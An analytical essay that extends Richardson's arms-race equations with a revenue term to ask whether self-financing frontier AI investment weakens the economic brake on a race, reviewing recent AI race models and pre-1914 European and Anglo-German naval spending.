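# Self-financing AI and the missing economic brake in arms race models

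## Richardson's equations and the fatigue term

An arms race model describes mathematically how rival powers build up weapons in response to each other. Most later work starts from a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist, meteorologist and Quaker who began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His book *Arms and Insecurity* brought the model to a wide audience in 1960, after his death. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the economist Ron Smith (2020) writes that analysts of arms races have organized their thinking around the two equations much as economists have around supply and demand curves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites the equations as the direct antecedent of its model of a race between attackers and defenders.

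Richardson assumed that arming is a drain. Weapons cost money to build and maintain and earn nothing, so a large stock of them slows a country's further arming. Spending on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems and their data centers, does not obviously fit that assumption, because companies sell what they build. *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI business was running at $37 billion a year by June 2026, up 123 percent, and investors put up capital in the hope of more. If the build-up pays for itself, Richardson's brake may be weaker than he supposed, or absent, or the build-up may even speed further spending. But whether it pays for itself is far from settled. The research group Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year up to early 2026, while the cash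 from their businesses was growing by about 23 percent.

### The two equations

Call the arms level of one side x and that of its rival y. Richardson wrote the yearly rate of change of each as

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The first term, ky, is the response to the rival, where the reaction coefficient k (l for the other side) measures how strongly a side arms for each unit its rival holds. The last term, g or h, is the grievance term, a constant for hostility that does not depend on either side's arms. A negative value represents goodwill. The middle term, −αx, is the fatigue term, by which a side's own arms level slows its further arming. The coefficients α and β are rates per year. With α at 0.5, a side with no rival and no grievance would shed half its arms in about 1.4 years.

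Richardson revised other parts of the model over the years but kept the cost term. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) describes the equations as an interaction of fear "with cost and with grievances". It also redefines x as threats minus co-operation, so that trade between rivals counts as negative arms. *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) discusses a version with extra terms for submissiveness, in which α and β measure "the objection to the cost of rearmament". In his book they stand for the "fatigue and expense of keeping up defenses", as quoted in the Florida State University lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. These wordings differ slightly, since a country can have the material expense without a political objection, or the objection without the expense.

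### When the race settles down

Set both rates of change to zero and each equation becomes a straight line. The lines cross at a single point unless αβ equals kl exactly, and at that point neither side's arms level changes:

x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl)

y₀ = (lg + αh) / (αβ − kl)

Whether the two sides move toward this resting point or away from it depends on one comparison. For positive α and β, the point is stable if αβ is greater than kl and unstable if it is smaller. The proof in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* is short. Measure each side's distance from the resting point and eliminate one of the two variables. What remains has solutions that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ solves

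λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

Both roots are real. Their sum is −(α + β) and their product is αβ − kl. When α and β are positive, both roots are negative, and every disturbance dies away, exactly when αβ exceeds kl. The signs matter because αβ can also exceed kl when α and β are both negative, and then both roots are positive and every disturbance grows.

In a symmetric example, let α = β = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 10, in any unit of arms. Then αβ (0.25) exceeds kl (0.09), so the race is stable, and the formula gives a resting level of 8 / 0.16 = 50 on each side. At that level, each side adds 15 a year in response to its rival and 10 out of grievance, while fatigue removes 25. A side with the same grievance but no armed rival would settle at 20, so rivalry accounts for the other 30. The effect of rivalry is limited because each extra unit on one side raises the other's resting level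 by k/α, or 0.6 of a unit, which in turn raises the first side's by 0.36 of a unit, and so on in shrinking rounds.

If the reaction coefficients double to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the product kl rises to 0.36, above 0.25, and each round is larger than the last. Two sides that start from zero pass 170 after ten years and 600 after twenty. The formula still gives a resting point, but it is at minus 100, which neither side can reach. Richardson suggested that such runaway growth could lead to war. Smith remarks that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

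Bankruptcy implies a budget ceiling, which the two equations leave out. This ceiling is the most a side can spend on armament or AI in a year, whatever its rival does. It has no effect until the side reaches it, whereas fatigue acts from the first unit. Economists who took up the model usually represented the budget constraint by adding national income as a variable, which makes the model more realistic but makes it harder to tell whether the ceiling or fatigue is restraining spending.

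Grievances are absent from the stability condition. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who wrote the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, thought this the most interesting result of the theory, well ahead of its fit to budgets before 1914. Hostility shifts the resting point but does not affect whether the sides approach it. With reaction coefficients of 0.6 and goodwill on both sides (g = h = −10), the resting point moves to plus 100. Two contented powers that both start above that level race upward without limit, and two that both start below it disarm. Only α and β, then, can restrain a race. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), called the finding "hardly profound or surprising", which is fair, since it amounts to saying that a race stops only if the cost of arming outweighs the fear that drives it. The result is still useful because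 it shows how heavily stability depends on a coefficient that Richardson assumed to be positive.

A brake can also act too late to stabilize an arms race. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) apply a lag to both the response to the rival and the cost of one's own arms, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction take time. They interpret αβ as "economic self-restraint" and kl as "mutual fear", and prove that even when αβ exceeds kl, the equilibrium becomes unstable once the lag passes a threshold. Their threshold is a third of the one an earlier author published, and comes to just under two years in the symmetric example. With a longer lag, each side responds to outdated conditions, and both sides' arms levels oscillate around 50 by growing amounts.

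### What α might stand for

Smith lists three possible readings of α: economic exhaustion, the speed at which a side adjusts toward a level it wants, and bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same under all three, so estimating α from budgets cannot show which is correct.

Richardson himself interpreted the fatigue term as exhaustion. It reflects the choice economists call guns versus butter, between military and civilian uses of the same resources. For example, building a destroyer takes up shipyard capacity that could have gone to a freighter. The usual measure is the defense burden, which is military spending as a share of national output. As the burden rises, each additional unit of arms displaces civilian goods that the country values more, so resistance to further arming grows.

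The adjustment reading does not require arms to be a burden. If a government wants a certain arms level x* and closes a fraction α of the gap each year, then dx/dt = α(x* − x). With a target of x* = (k/α)y + g/α, this is exactly Richardson's equation. In the symmetric example, the target is 20 units plus 0.6 times the rival's arms level. Growth slows as x nears x* because the government has nearly reached the level it wanted, and it would slow in the same way if arms were free. On this reading, a large α suggests quick procurement, and perhaps even ample money. Faster adjustment does not add to stability, because a government that adjusts twice as fast toward the same target doubles both α and k, which leaves the comparison between αβ and kl unchanged.

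Smith mentions bureaucratic inertia only in a phrase. It could mean that ministries base each year's budget on the previous year's. This habit would make arms levels depend heavily on those of the year before, and Smith notes that arms in the previous period are typically a very strong predictor of arms now. Such inertia slows both increases and reductions in arms, regardless of who pays for them.

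The readings differ in what would happen to α if the weapons began to earn enough to cover their own upkeep. α would fall, perhaps to zero, if it represents exhaustion, but would stay the same under the other two readings. Exhaustion is the only one of the three that is an economic brake, and so the only one that revenue from an arms-like good could weaken.

Richardson came close to this distinction himself. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets out his rivalry variant, in which a side responds to the difference between its rival's arms and its own:

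dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g

The coefficient of x is now K + α, so an analyst who took all of it for fatigue would overstate the brake. With positive α and β this variant is always stable, and Richardson judged it inadequate for that reason, since arms races do occur. The stability comes from the fatigue coefficients, α and β. If both are zero and the grievances are positive, the sides still close the gap between them, but their combined arms grow without limit because rivals who only want to match each other have no reason to stop at any particular level.

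Statistical studies have not established what α is in practice. Smith concludes from decades of estimates that there is limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 looked like the best case, but that relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Steady exponential growth also proves little, since a military-industrial complex can produce it without a rival. We can probably learn more about the brake by looking at who bore the cost of a build-up than by estimating another coefficient.

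Richardson made only modest claims for his equations as psychology, writing that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". According to Rapoport, he considered strategy and prudence relevant but left them out to get a crude model that he could solve and others could refine. Later theorists showed that deliberate choices can also produce equations of this form. In 1975, Michael Intriligator derived equations of this type from the optimal strategies of two sides in a nuclear war. Richardson's remark still matters for AI because a fatigue term represents an automatic response to the burden a side already carries. A company that orders a data center has usually forecast what the building will earn, and if its board believes the forecast, the expected income can weaken the brake years before any of it arrives. Spending can also halt while the company still has plenty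 of cash if the board loses confidence in the forecast.

### Money in, money out

Company accounts separately record the cost and the return that α combines. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it pays for capex, and free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Deloitte's *Presentation of Free Cash Flow* reproduces a warning from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that free cash flow has no uniform definition, so figures from two companies may not match. Finance leases complicate the figures further because they commit a company to years of payments but take little cash at signing. Epoch AI leaves out new finance leases when it compares cash spent with cash earned.

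A coverage ratio is money coming in divided by money going out over the same period, and it means little unless we specify which inflows and outflows it counts. The Next Web (2026) reported, for example, that Amazon had operating cash flow of $148.5 billion and free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026. Capex therefore took about $147 billion, and operating cash flow covered it 1.01 times. The same report's figures for the year before imply a ratio of about 1.3. Even a high ratio would not show that AI pays for itself, because Amazon's cash also comes from shopping and advertising, and profits from an old business can fund an unprofitable new one for a long time.

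The return enters the equations as a second coefficient, ρ, which is the amount each unit of capability earns in a year that its owner reinvests in more capability. The net burden is then α − ρ, where α is the fatigue coefficient. For a battleship, ρ is zero and the net burden is α, but both coefficients are open to dispute for a data center.

Four questions help to determine them, and they apply equally to three military build-ups (Europe before 1914, the Soviet Union, and the defense increases since 1946) and to five parts of the AI build-up of 2023 to 2026: the cloud companies, the AI developer Anthropic, outside finance, electricity supply and China. The first is who pays, because taxpayers, customers, lenders and shareholders tire at different rates. The second is what comes back, which may be revenue, security that doesn't appear in any accounts, or nothing. The third is what has actually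 limited the spending so far, which excludes costs that people complain about but don't act on. The fourth is how that limit would enter the equations. It might be a larger α, a smaller ρ, a budget ceiling, or a change in k or g that has nothing to do with cost. A treaty that calms both sides can slow spending as much as a shortage of money can, but only the shortage counts as fatigue.

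## What happens in the equations when capability earns money

The return ρ is the cash a unit of capability earns in a year, multiplied by the share its owner spends on more capability and divided by the price of a new unit. If a data center costs $10 billion and earns $2 billion a year, and its owner reinvests half of that, ρ is 0.1, so each unit pays for a tenth of another every year. Running costs subtracted before calculating ρ should be left out of α, because counting them twice makes the brake look stronger than it is.

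Adding ρx to Richardson's first equation gives

dx/dt = ky − (α − ρ)x + g

with the matching change for the rival. The substitution is an illustration. None of the published models described below makes it in this form, though two come close. It also rests on two generous assumptions, that the thousandth unit earns as much as the first and that money turns into working capability at once. Data centers take time to build and compete for the same customers, so a real return would be smaller and later than a constant ρ implies.

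### From a weaker brake to none

In the earlier symmetric example, both sides have α = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 10. As long as the two sides stay equal, each has its equilibrium at g / (α − ρ − k). The table shows how they change over time, starting from zero.

| Return ρ | Net burden α − ρ | Resting level | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 32 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 39 | 86 |
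| 0.15 | 0.35 | 200 | 44 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | none | 50 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | none | 65 | 639 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | none | 160 | about 74,500 |

Raising the return, ρ, from zero to 0.1 adds 50 units to the resting level, and raising it by another 0.05 adds 100 more. The resting level rises faster as the gap between the net burden and the reaction coefficient narrows. That gap starts at only 0.2, so it closes when ρ reaches 0.2, and each side then adds 10 units a year indefinitely. Capability is then earning back just two-fifths of what fatigue takes away, so a race can lose its resting level long before the build-up pays for itself.

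When ρ is between 0.2 and 0.5, each side keeps growing only if its rival does too. With ρ at 0.3, a side whose rival froze at 50 units would settle at 125, so if one side stops growing, the other eventually stops as well. When ρ is above 0.5, the net burden is negative and each side grows even if its rival stands still. A treaty that removed all fear of the rival would then slow the build-up but not stop it.

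These cases are hard to tell apart in the first few years. After five years, a side that will settle at 100 has 39 units and one that will never settle has 50, and loose accounting could easily hide the difference. Statistics help little with so short a record. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, warned that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must explain more than 99 percent of the variation for its fit to count as significant. Estimates from short series of stable processes also tend to understate how much of last year's level carries over, which exaggerates the brake. Rattinger knew of no analysis of the same bias for explosive processes, which is what the model produces once ρ passes 0.2.

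The product test can give the wrong answer when both net burdens are negative, just as it could if α and β were negative. With ρ at 0.9, both net burdens are −0.4 and their product is 0.16, which exceeds the kl value of 0.09. Yet the roots of the characteristic equation are 0.7 and 0.1, so every disturbance grows. An analyst who checked only the product would conclude that raising the return from 0.6 to 0.9 had stabilized the race. Stability also requires the sum of the two net burdens to be positive. Faria and Martynyuk include both the sum and the product in their equations, but they don't need to check the sum because they assume that each country's expense coefficient is positive.

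If the first side has a ρ of 0.1 and the second earns nothing, the resting levels become about 73 and 64. The second side maintains 14 more units than before, entirely at its own expense, because it reacts to a rival whose arms have become cheaper to hold. The resting point disappears when the first side's return reaches 0.32, so a single self-financing power can destabilize a race even if its rival's fatigue is not reduced at all.

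Revenue has one steadying effect, which applies only while a resting level exists. Under Faria and Martynyuk's formula for delayed reactions, lowering the net burden from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the longest lag at which the symmetric example remains stable from 1.96 to 2.24 years, provided revenue arrives with the same lag as everything else. This happens because a weaker brake overcorrects less when it acts on old information.

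### Caspary's ceiling

The analysis so far treats α as a cost. In *Richardson's Model of Arms Races*, published in International Studies Quarterly in 1967, the political scientist William Caspary showed what happens if α is only a speed of adjustment, the second of Smith's three readings. If a side wants K units of arms for each unit its rival holds, then k equals αK, and Richardson's stability condition αβ > kl reduces to KL < 1, where L is the rival's desired ratio. Economic restraint no longer affects stability, so a rich country and a nearly bankrupt one with the same ambitions would either both meet the condition or both fail it. Subtracting ρ from α therefore makes sense only if cost was limiting the build-up, or if the owner routinely reinvests.

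Caspary's alternative adds a budget to the model. A side can spend at most C a year on arms, and upkeep of its existing stock x takes Mx of that, leaving C − Mx for new arms. Fear of the rival affects how much of this remainder the side spends, but not how large the remainder is. As x approaches C/M, upkeep takes the whole budget and growth stops, however much the side fears its rival.

Rattinger judged Caspary's model the most elaborate treatment of how economic burdens inhibit arms races, and noted that the statistical studies that followed used much cruder versions of the cost constraint. This was largely because Caspary's equations are nonlinear in the coefficients a researcher would want to estimate, so standard regression cannot recover them. The more realistic account of cost therefore remained mostly untested.

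Caspary held the budget ceiling fixed. If a company sells what it builds, its ceiling may instead rise with its stock of capability, x. The ceiling is then C₀ + rx, where C₀ is money from elsewhere and r is the yearly income each unit adds to the budget. The amount left for new capability becomes C₀ − (M − r)x, and growth stops at C₀ / (M − r). With C₀ = 100 and M = 1, the limit is 100 when capability earns nothing, 200 at r = 0.5, and 1,000 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 there is no limit. Borrowing raises C₀ for as long as lenders agree, but it does not change r.

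The two versions differ in how much revenue is needed to remove the limit. In Richardson's linear form with the numbers above, earnings equal to 40 percent of fatigue are enough, because the reaction to the rival offsets the rest. In Caspary's form, earnings must cover all of upkeep, however strong the rivalry. Richardson's form suits an owner who cuts back a little with each extra dollar of cost, while Caspary's suits one who spends freely until the money runs out. AI companies probably do some of each, so evidence that revenue covers, say, half of upkeep would not by itself show whether a limit exists.

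### Growing economies and falling costs

Both models leave out the rest of the economy, which pays for the arms and which the arms may damage. Metz and Viorel (2020), in *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race*, join Richardson's reactions to the Solow–Swan growth model, in which a country adds to its capital out of savings while existing capital wears out. Write K₁ for the first country's capital per worker. In their worked example it changes as

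dK₁/dt = a₁K₁^(1/3) − bK₁ − qs₂K₁

where a₁ measures technology, b is the rate of wear and q caps the share that can go to the military. The two countries' security levels always add up to one, so the rival's security s₂ is also the first country's insecurity. The more insecure a country feels, the more capital it gives up.

For two equal countries with a = 0.15, b = 0.06 and q = 0.1, their formula gives a long-run capital level of 1.59, compared with 3.95 with no military spending. The race leaves each country with about 60 percent less capital and neither more secure than the other. When the first country's technology is 1.2 times as good, its capital ends up 2.2 times as large as its rival's. Metz and Viorel take this as support for the view that racing a technologically superior opponent is economically ruinous. Without the race, the growth model would still turn a technology ratio of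 1.2 into a capital ratio of 1.31, so the race accounts for most of the gap, but not all of it. The weaker country gives up 6.9 percent of its capital a year and the stronger one 3.1 percent.

In this model, arming can only reduce capital. If capability earned a return ρK, the equal countries would still reach a limit, though a higher one, as long as ρ stayed below 0.11, the sum of wear and the military drain. They would do so because ordinary investment yields less as capital accumulates. Above 0.11, there would be no limit. This is closer to Caspary's answer than to Richardson's.

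The cost of each weapon can also fall as a side builds more. Brito and Intriligator (1999) argue in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race* that electronics and software have given weapons production increasing returns to scale, whereas Richardson's model assumes constant or diminishing ones. A race with increasing returns can have several stable levels of armament. Both sides are better off at a lower one, so an arms control agreement could move them down without either making a sacrifice. Rivals might also specialize and trade weapons with each other, or a third country might sell to both. Brito and Intriligator conclude that their approach should replace Richardson's.

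A return that jumps at a threshold produces the same pattern in the symmetric example. Suppose ρ is zero while each side holds fewer than 80 units and 0.15 once it holds more, perhaps because only large systems attract customers. Two sides that start below 80 settle at 50, and two that start above it settle at 200, even if their fears and grievances are identical. A temporary push, such as cheap credit, could carry both sides past the threshold, and they would stay at the higher level after the credit ended.

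The claim that both sides prefer the lower level is harder to apply to AI companies. It holds for missiles because missiles are a burden. If capability earns more than it costs, each company may prefer the higher level, and an agreement to stay at the lower one would then have to compensate them for lost income.

The two economists have made a related argument about the kind of capital that arms require. They hold that the cost of acquiring weapons was the binding constraint in the Anglo-German naval race and the US–Soviet missile race. Modern technology has loosened that constraint, they argue, because human and social capital now matter more than physical capital, and their model of this change makes a stable equilibrium unlikely. Frontier AI still requires an enormous amount of physical capital, so the constraint would have to loosen for a different reason, namely that customers pay for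 that capital. Whether they will is an open question.

### Profit in recent models of AI races

Most of the formal AI race models that economists and other modelers produced in 2026 include profit. In nearly all of them, firms race for profit but don't use it to fund the race.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment. A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a flow of e^(pA − qB), where p and q are positive and p is larger, so both earn more when they advance together. The model assumes "no direct cost of development". The maximum speed is one regardless of a firm's earnings, so profit gives a firm a reason to develop faster but does not raise the speed it can reach.

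The only brake, in place of fatigue, is the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk arises when capability runs ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a steady speed v. For two firms that start level with the threshold, keeping pace with it is worth at least as much as racing forever only if the effective disaster rate is at least (1 − v)(p − q), the profit growth they would give up by keeping pace. If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the rate has to reach 10 percent a year. The more lucrative AI is, the higher this rate must be to slow the firms down.

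In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, stopping is permanent, but a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. It gives up only the extra profit from more capability and any business that a still-advancing rival takes from it. The baseline payoff also has no cost term. A firm deciding whether to continue compares the proportional gain in profit from further scaling with the risk of disaster.

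*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) comes from a different tradition, experiments on how people and language models play an idealized race. Two companies choose safe or unsafe development each round and collect a payoff from a fixed table. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always has the higher immediate payoff, but each unsafe round adds to the company's private risk. A company can lose everything to an accident, but it cannot run out of money during the race.

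Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than a race. In Gan's model (2026), from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs compete for a commercial prize at the end of the race. They divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and that power doubles every six months whatever they do. Research takes capacity away from customers, but the labs' payoff doesn't include the lost sales, so a lab can neglect its customers for the whole race without financial harm.

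In Gan's model, the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months. Under a common rule on research, it would last 69 months. Gan attributes most of the difference to the prize. But the 18 months is an input from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the prize's incentive so that labs devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how strong the commercial motive would have to be to explain such a race, but it cannot show that the motive is that strong or that anyone could afford to act on it.

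ρ depends on how a lab divides its computing power, because only the part that serves paying customers earns money directly. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), that part took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's computing expenditure in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. If it made up 27 percent of the stock and returned 0.4 a year, ρ for the whole stock would be about 0.11. A lab that shifts capacity into research lowers its present return in the hope of a higher one later, so rivalry can weaken self-financing in the short run if it prompts this shift.

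Competition may also lower the return by dividing the customers. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers that earn revenue and pay for energy, and finds that adding a competitor can reduce the private return to further capability and make developers more sensitive to their costs. A dominant developer has the stronger incentive to expand. We can represent this in the net-burden equation by assuming that each unit a rival holds removes revenue that would have paid for 0.1 of a unit. The effective reaction coefficient then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and a race with ρ at 0.2, which had no resting level before, now has one at 100. A strong rival both raises k through fear and lowers it through lost sales.

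Costs are explicit in two of the models. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes a contest in which firms commit too many resources because they are competing for a few dominant positions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the cost of releasing a new model at between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the leading developers' combined annual revenue. If revenue doubles and the release costs the same, this share halves, much as a rising ρ would reduce the effect of α. The paper's release game has an equilibrium without randomized choices when the cost is between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of that revenue. In the game, a firm whose rivals keep pace prefers either to jump ahead or to fall back, which casts doubt on Richardson's smooth reaction term, ky.

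Reinvestment itself appears in Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, one of the two near matches for the net burden. Their equation for capital is

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ

where r is the reinvestment rate, δ is depreciation and χ is the cost of deployment. When the exponent ζ equals one, the first two terms become (r − δ)K, which is the net burden with its sign reversed. They are interested in growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which requires ζ above one and a large enough start. Ordinary exponential growth needs only ζ = 1 and r above δ. Below one, the limit returns. With ζ at 0.5, r at twice δ and no deployment cost, capital settles at 4 units, even though the first unit earned twice what it lost to depreciation. The model has a single actor, so there is no rival to react to.

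The other near match includes a rival but no revenue. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a cyberattacker whose capability grows at a rate of μe^(−θP) − δ. Here μ is the underlying growth rate, δ is depreciation, P is the defender's stock of preventive measures, and θ is how strongly each measure weakens the attacker's growth. If μ is twice δ and θ is 1, the rate turns negative once P exceeds 0.69. The attacker erodes prevention as it grows, so the race ends in either containment or runaway growth, depending on its starting conditions.

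In a separate calculation, Nagaraj and Lee give the attacker a cost that rises with the square of its effort. Richardson's fatigue rises only in proportion to the stock, so a proportional return can cancel it at every scale, but a cost that rises faster than the stock eventually exceeds any such return. In the last row of the table, each side passes 74,000 units in twenty years. Adding a drain of 0.001x², which removes only 2.5 units a year at a stock of 50, makes both sides level off at about 424. A build-up with no economic brake while it is small could therefore meet one when it is large, if chips, power or customers become harder to find as it grows.

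## European arms budgets before the First World War

Richardson tested his equations on the arms race before 1914 between France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Taxpayers and lenders paid for the arms. Gunmakers such as Krupp profited from them, but the governments earned nothing, so the return ρ was zero and fatigue should have had its full effect.

### Richardson's four points

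*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces the defense budgets he used, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

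Because the alliances were of similar size, Richardson assumed that k = l and α = β. Adding his two equations then gives a single equation for the total:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + g + h

He also subtracted trade, which he took as a measure of cooperation, from each alliance's arms budget. If U and V are the two alliances' budgets, and U₀ and V₀ are their exports to each other, then x = U − U₀ and y = V − V₀, so a pound of exports to the rival cancels a pound of arms. Because he held trade constant over the period, a plot of the yearly increase in the combined budget against its level should be a straight line with slope k − α. Trade shifts this line sideways without changing its slope.

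For each pair of consecutive years, Richardson plotted the increase in spending against the average of the two totals. The increase was £5.6 million at an average of £202.0 million, £10.1 million at £209.85 million, £23.8 million at £226.8 million, and £50.3 million at £263.85 million. He wrote that the points lie "closer, indeed, than one might expect" to a line (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Tipping Point*, 2016). The line has a slope of about 0.73 a year and reaches zero growth at about £195 million. Spending above that level roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

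Richardson took £195 million to be the amount of defense spending that good will between the alliances would have offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, so on his account the race began with an excess of only £4 million. But the £195 million figure combines the effects of trade and grievances. It equals the value of cooperation only if the grievances g and h added up to zero. If they were pushing spending up by £10 million a year, cooperation must have been worth about £209 million. Budgets alone can't separate the two effects, and treating a pound of exports as offsetting a pound of arms spending is a convention.

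### Why the fit cannot measure fatigue

The slope gives the difference between k and α but neither value separately. It would be 0.73 with no fatigue (α = 0) and k = 0.73, or with α = 0.5 and k = 1.23. The fit shows only that fatigue, whatever its strength, was too weak to stop the race, even though arming was a pure cost.

A separate value for α has to come from outside the budgets. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, suggest that the restraint from cost acts over the lifetime of a national parliament. With a five-year parliament, α is 0.2 and k is 0.93, so this restraint cancelled just over a fifth of the reaction to the rival. There is some logic to this, since voters who resent the taxes can remove the government at the next election, but it is an assumption about politics, not a measurement.

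Richardson's assumptions offer another way to separate the coefficients. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a line for the gap between the two alliances' budgets, with slope −(k + α). The gap should change more slowly as it nears a resting value. Instead, the Franco-Russian lead widened faster each year, from £31 million in 1909 to 34, 41 and then 51 million in 1912, before falling to 44 million when Germany's budget jumped. A line fitted to the four yearly changes has a slope of −0.26 and explains only about 6 percent of the variation, whereas Richardson's line for the total explains 99.9 percent. Combined with his slope, it would make α about −0.24, which would mean that an alliance's existing arms spending led it to spend more. The fit is too poor to trust that value, but it shows that equations which describe the total very well can fail to describe the two sides separately.

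The four points also fit many other models. Any total whose yearly increases grow by a constant ratio falls exactly on a line in Richardson's plot. If each alliance had ignored the other and expanded at 0.73 a year from some base level, under pressure from its own generals and arms makers, the total would have followed the same line. Smith calls this an identification problem, and notes that two countries responding to a third could also produce exponential growth. The points are also not independent, because the totals for 1910, 1911 and 1912 are each used in two of them.

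The two-bloc picture may be too simple. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) examines sixteen countries between 1870 and 1913 and finds that they responded to enemies' threats and to potential allies' spending, often across alliance lines. Military restraint in Britain and the United States encouraged other states to spend more.

Historical records are a better guide than the regression to how much of the growth was domestic. In *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, the historian David Stevenson (2016) describes how good harvests after 1909 raised Russian government revenue, much of which went into rearmament. Part of the slope therefore reflects an increase in what Russia could afford rather than in its fear of Germany. But Stevenson also describes how the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 encouraged Germany's army law of 1913, which in turn prompted France to lengthen military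 service from two years to three. He concludes from parliamentary debates and confidential files that by 1913 the powers were mainly reacting to events abroad. That makes purely domestic growth unlikely, although it doesn't show that any of the regression's coefficients are accurate.

### The cost of the Anglo-German naval race

Richardson's table leaves out Britain, so it doesn't show the Anglo-German naval rivalry. Brito and Intriligator, among others, think cost was the binding constraint in that rivalry. The table includes Germany's naval spending only as part of the German total. Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Germany's navy estimates for 1911–12 came to £22.0 million (Hansard, 1912). That is about a third of the German figure in the table.

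Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Navy Office, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. The historian Matthew Seligmann explains in a chapter of Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) that Tirpitz planned to save money with conscript crews, smaller guns and ships built only for the North Sea. Admiral John Fisher, the Royal Navy's professional head from 1904, upset this plan by making each class of battleship better than the last. HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, cost £1.78 million, and HMS Queen Elizabeth, eight years later, cost £3.01 million. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million to 45 million marks, and Germany also had to dredge its shallow harbors to take the larger ships.

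Fisher knew that Britain could bear these costs more easily. When Tirpitz asked through a back channel in 1908 whether Britain would agree to limit the size of ships and guns, Fisher refused. Richardson's α is a property of the country that arms, but here Britain was deliberately raising Germany's α. Between 1905 and 1914 Germany's naval budget rose by 105 percent, to 478.9 million marks. Britain's rose by 32 percent over roughly the same period, to £48.7 million, still about twice Germany's.

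Both governments had trouble finding the money. Britain's Liberal government wanted to spend on social programs, and David Lloyd George, the finance minister, resented the Admiralty's demands. His "People's Budget" of 1909 raised new taxes for both social programs and the navy, and set off a constitutional crisis. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), treats the budget as a signal that Britain would raise whatever money it needed to stay ahead. In Germany, domestic political obstacles made new revenue increasingly hard to raise, and Stevenson writes that spending on battleships and then on the army pushed the Reich, the central government, into deficit.

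The historian Niall Ferguson argues in a 1994 article, excerpted as *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, that Germany's economy could have supported more military spending. He blames Prussia's Conservative party, and politicians elsewhere in Germany who guarded the powers of their own states, for limiting how much money the central government could raise. Seligmann's chapter describes a tax base too small to sustain the race, which is compatible with Ferguson's account if powerful groups kept it small.

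The available burden figures, though rough, support Ferguson. MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights and is not an authority on public finance, puts Germany's defense burden before 1914 at about 4 percent of output. Stevenson describes the great powers' burdens as high by nineteenth-century standards but much lower than those of the late 1930s or the tensest years of the Cold War. Yet defense took 45 percent of Germany's national budget in 1910, the highest share of any major power, according to Macmillan's *The Race to Arms*, a textbook excerpt. If both German figures are about right, the whole national budget was only about 9 percent of output. German defense spending was limited by what the government could tax, which was far less than what the country produced.

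### Money or strategy

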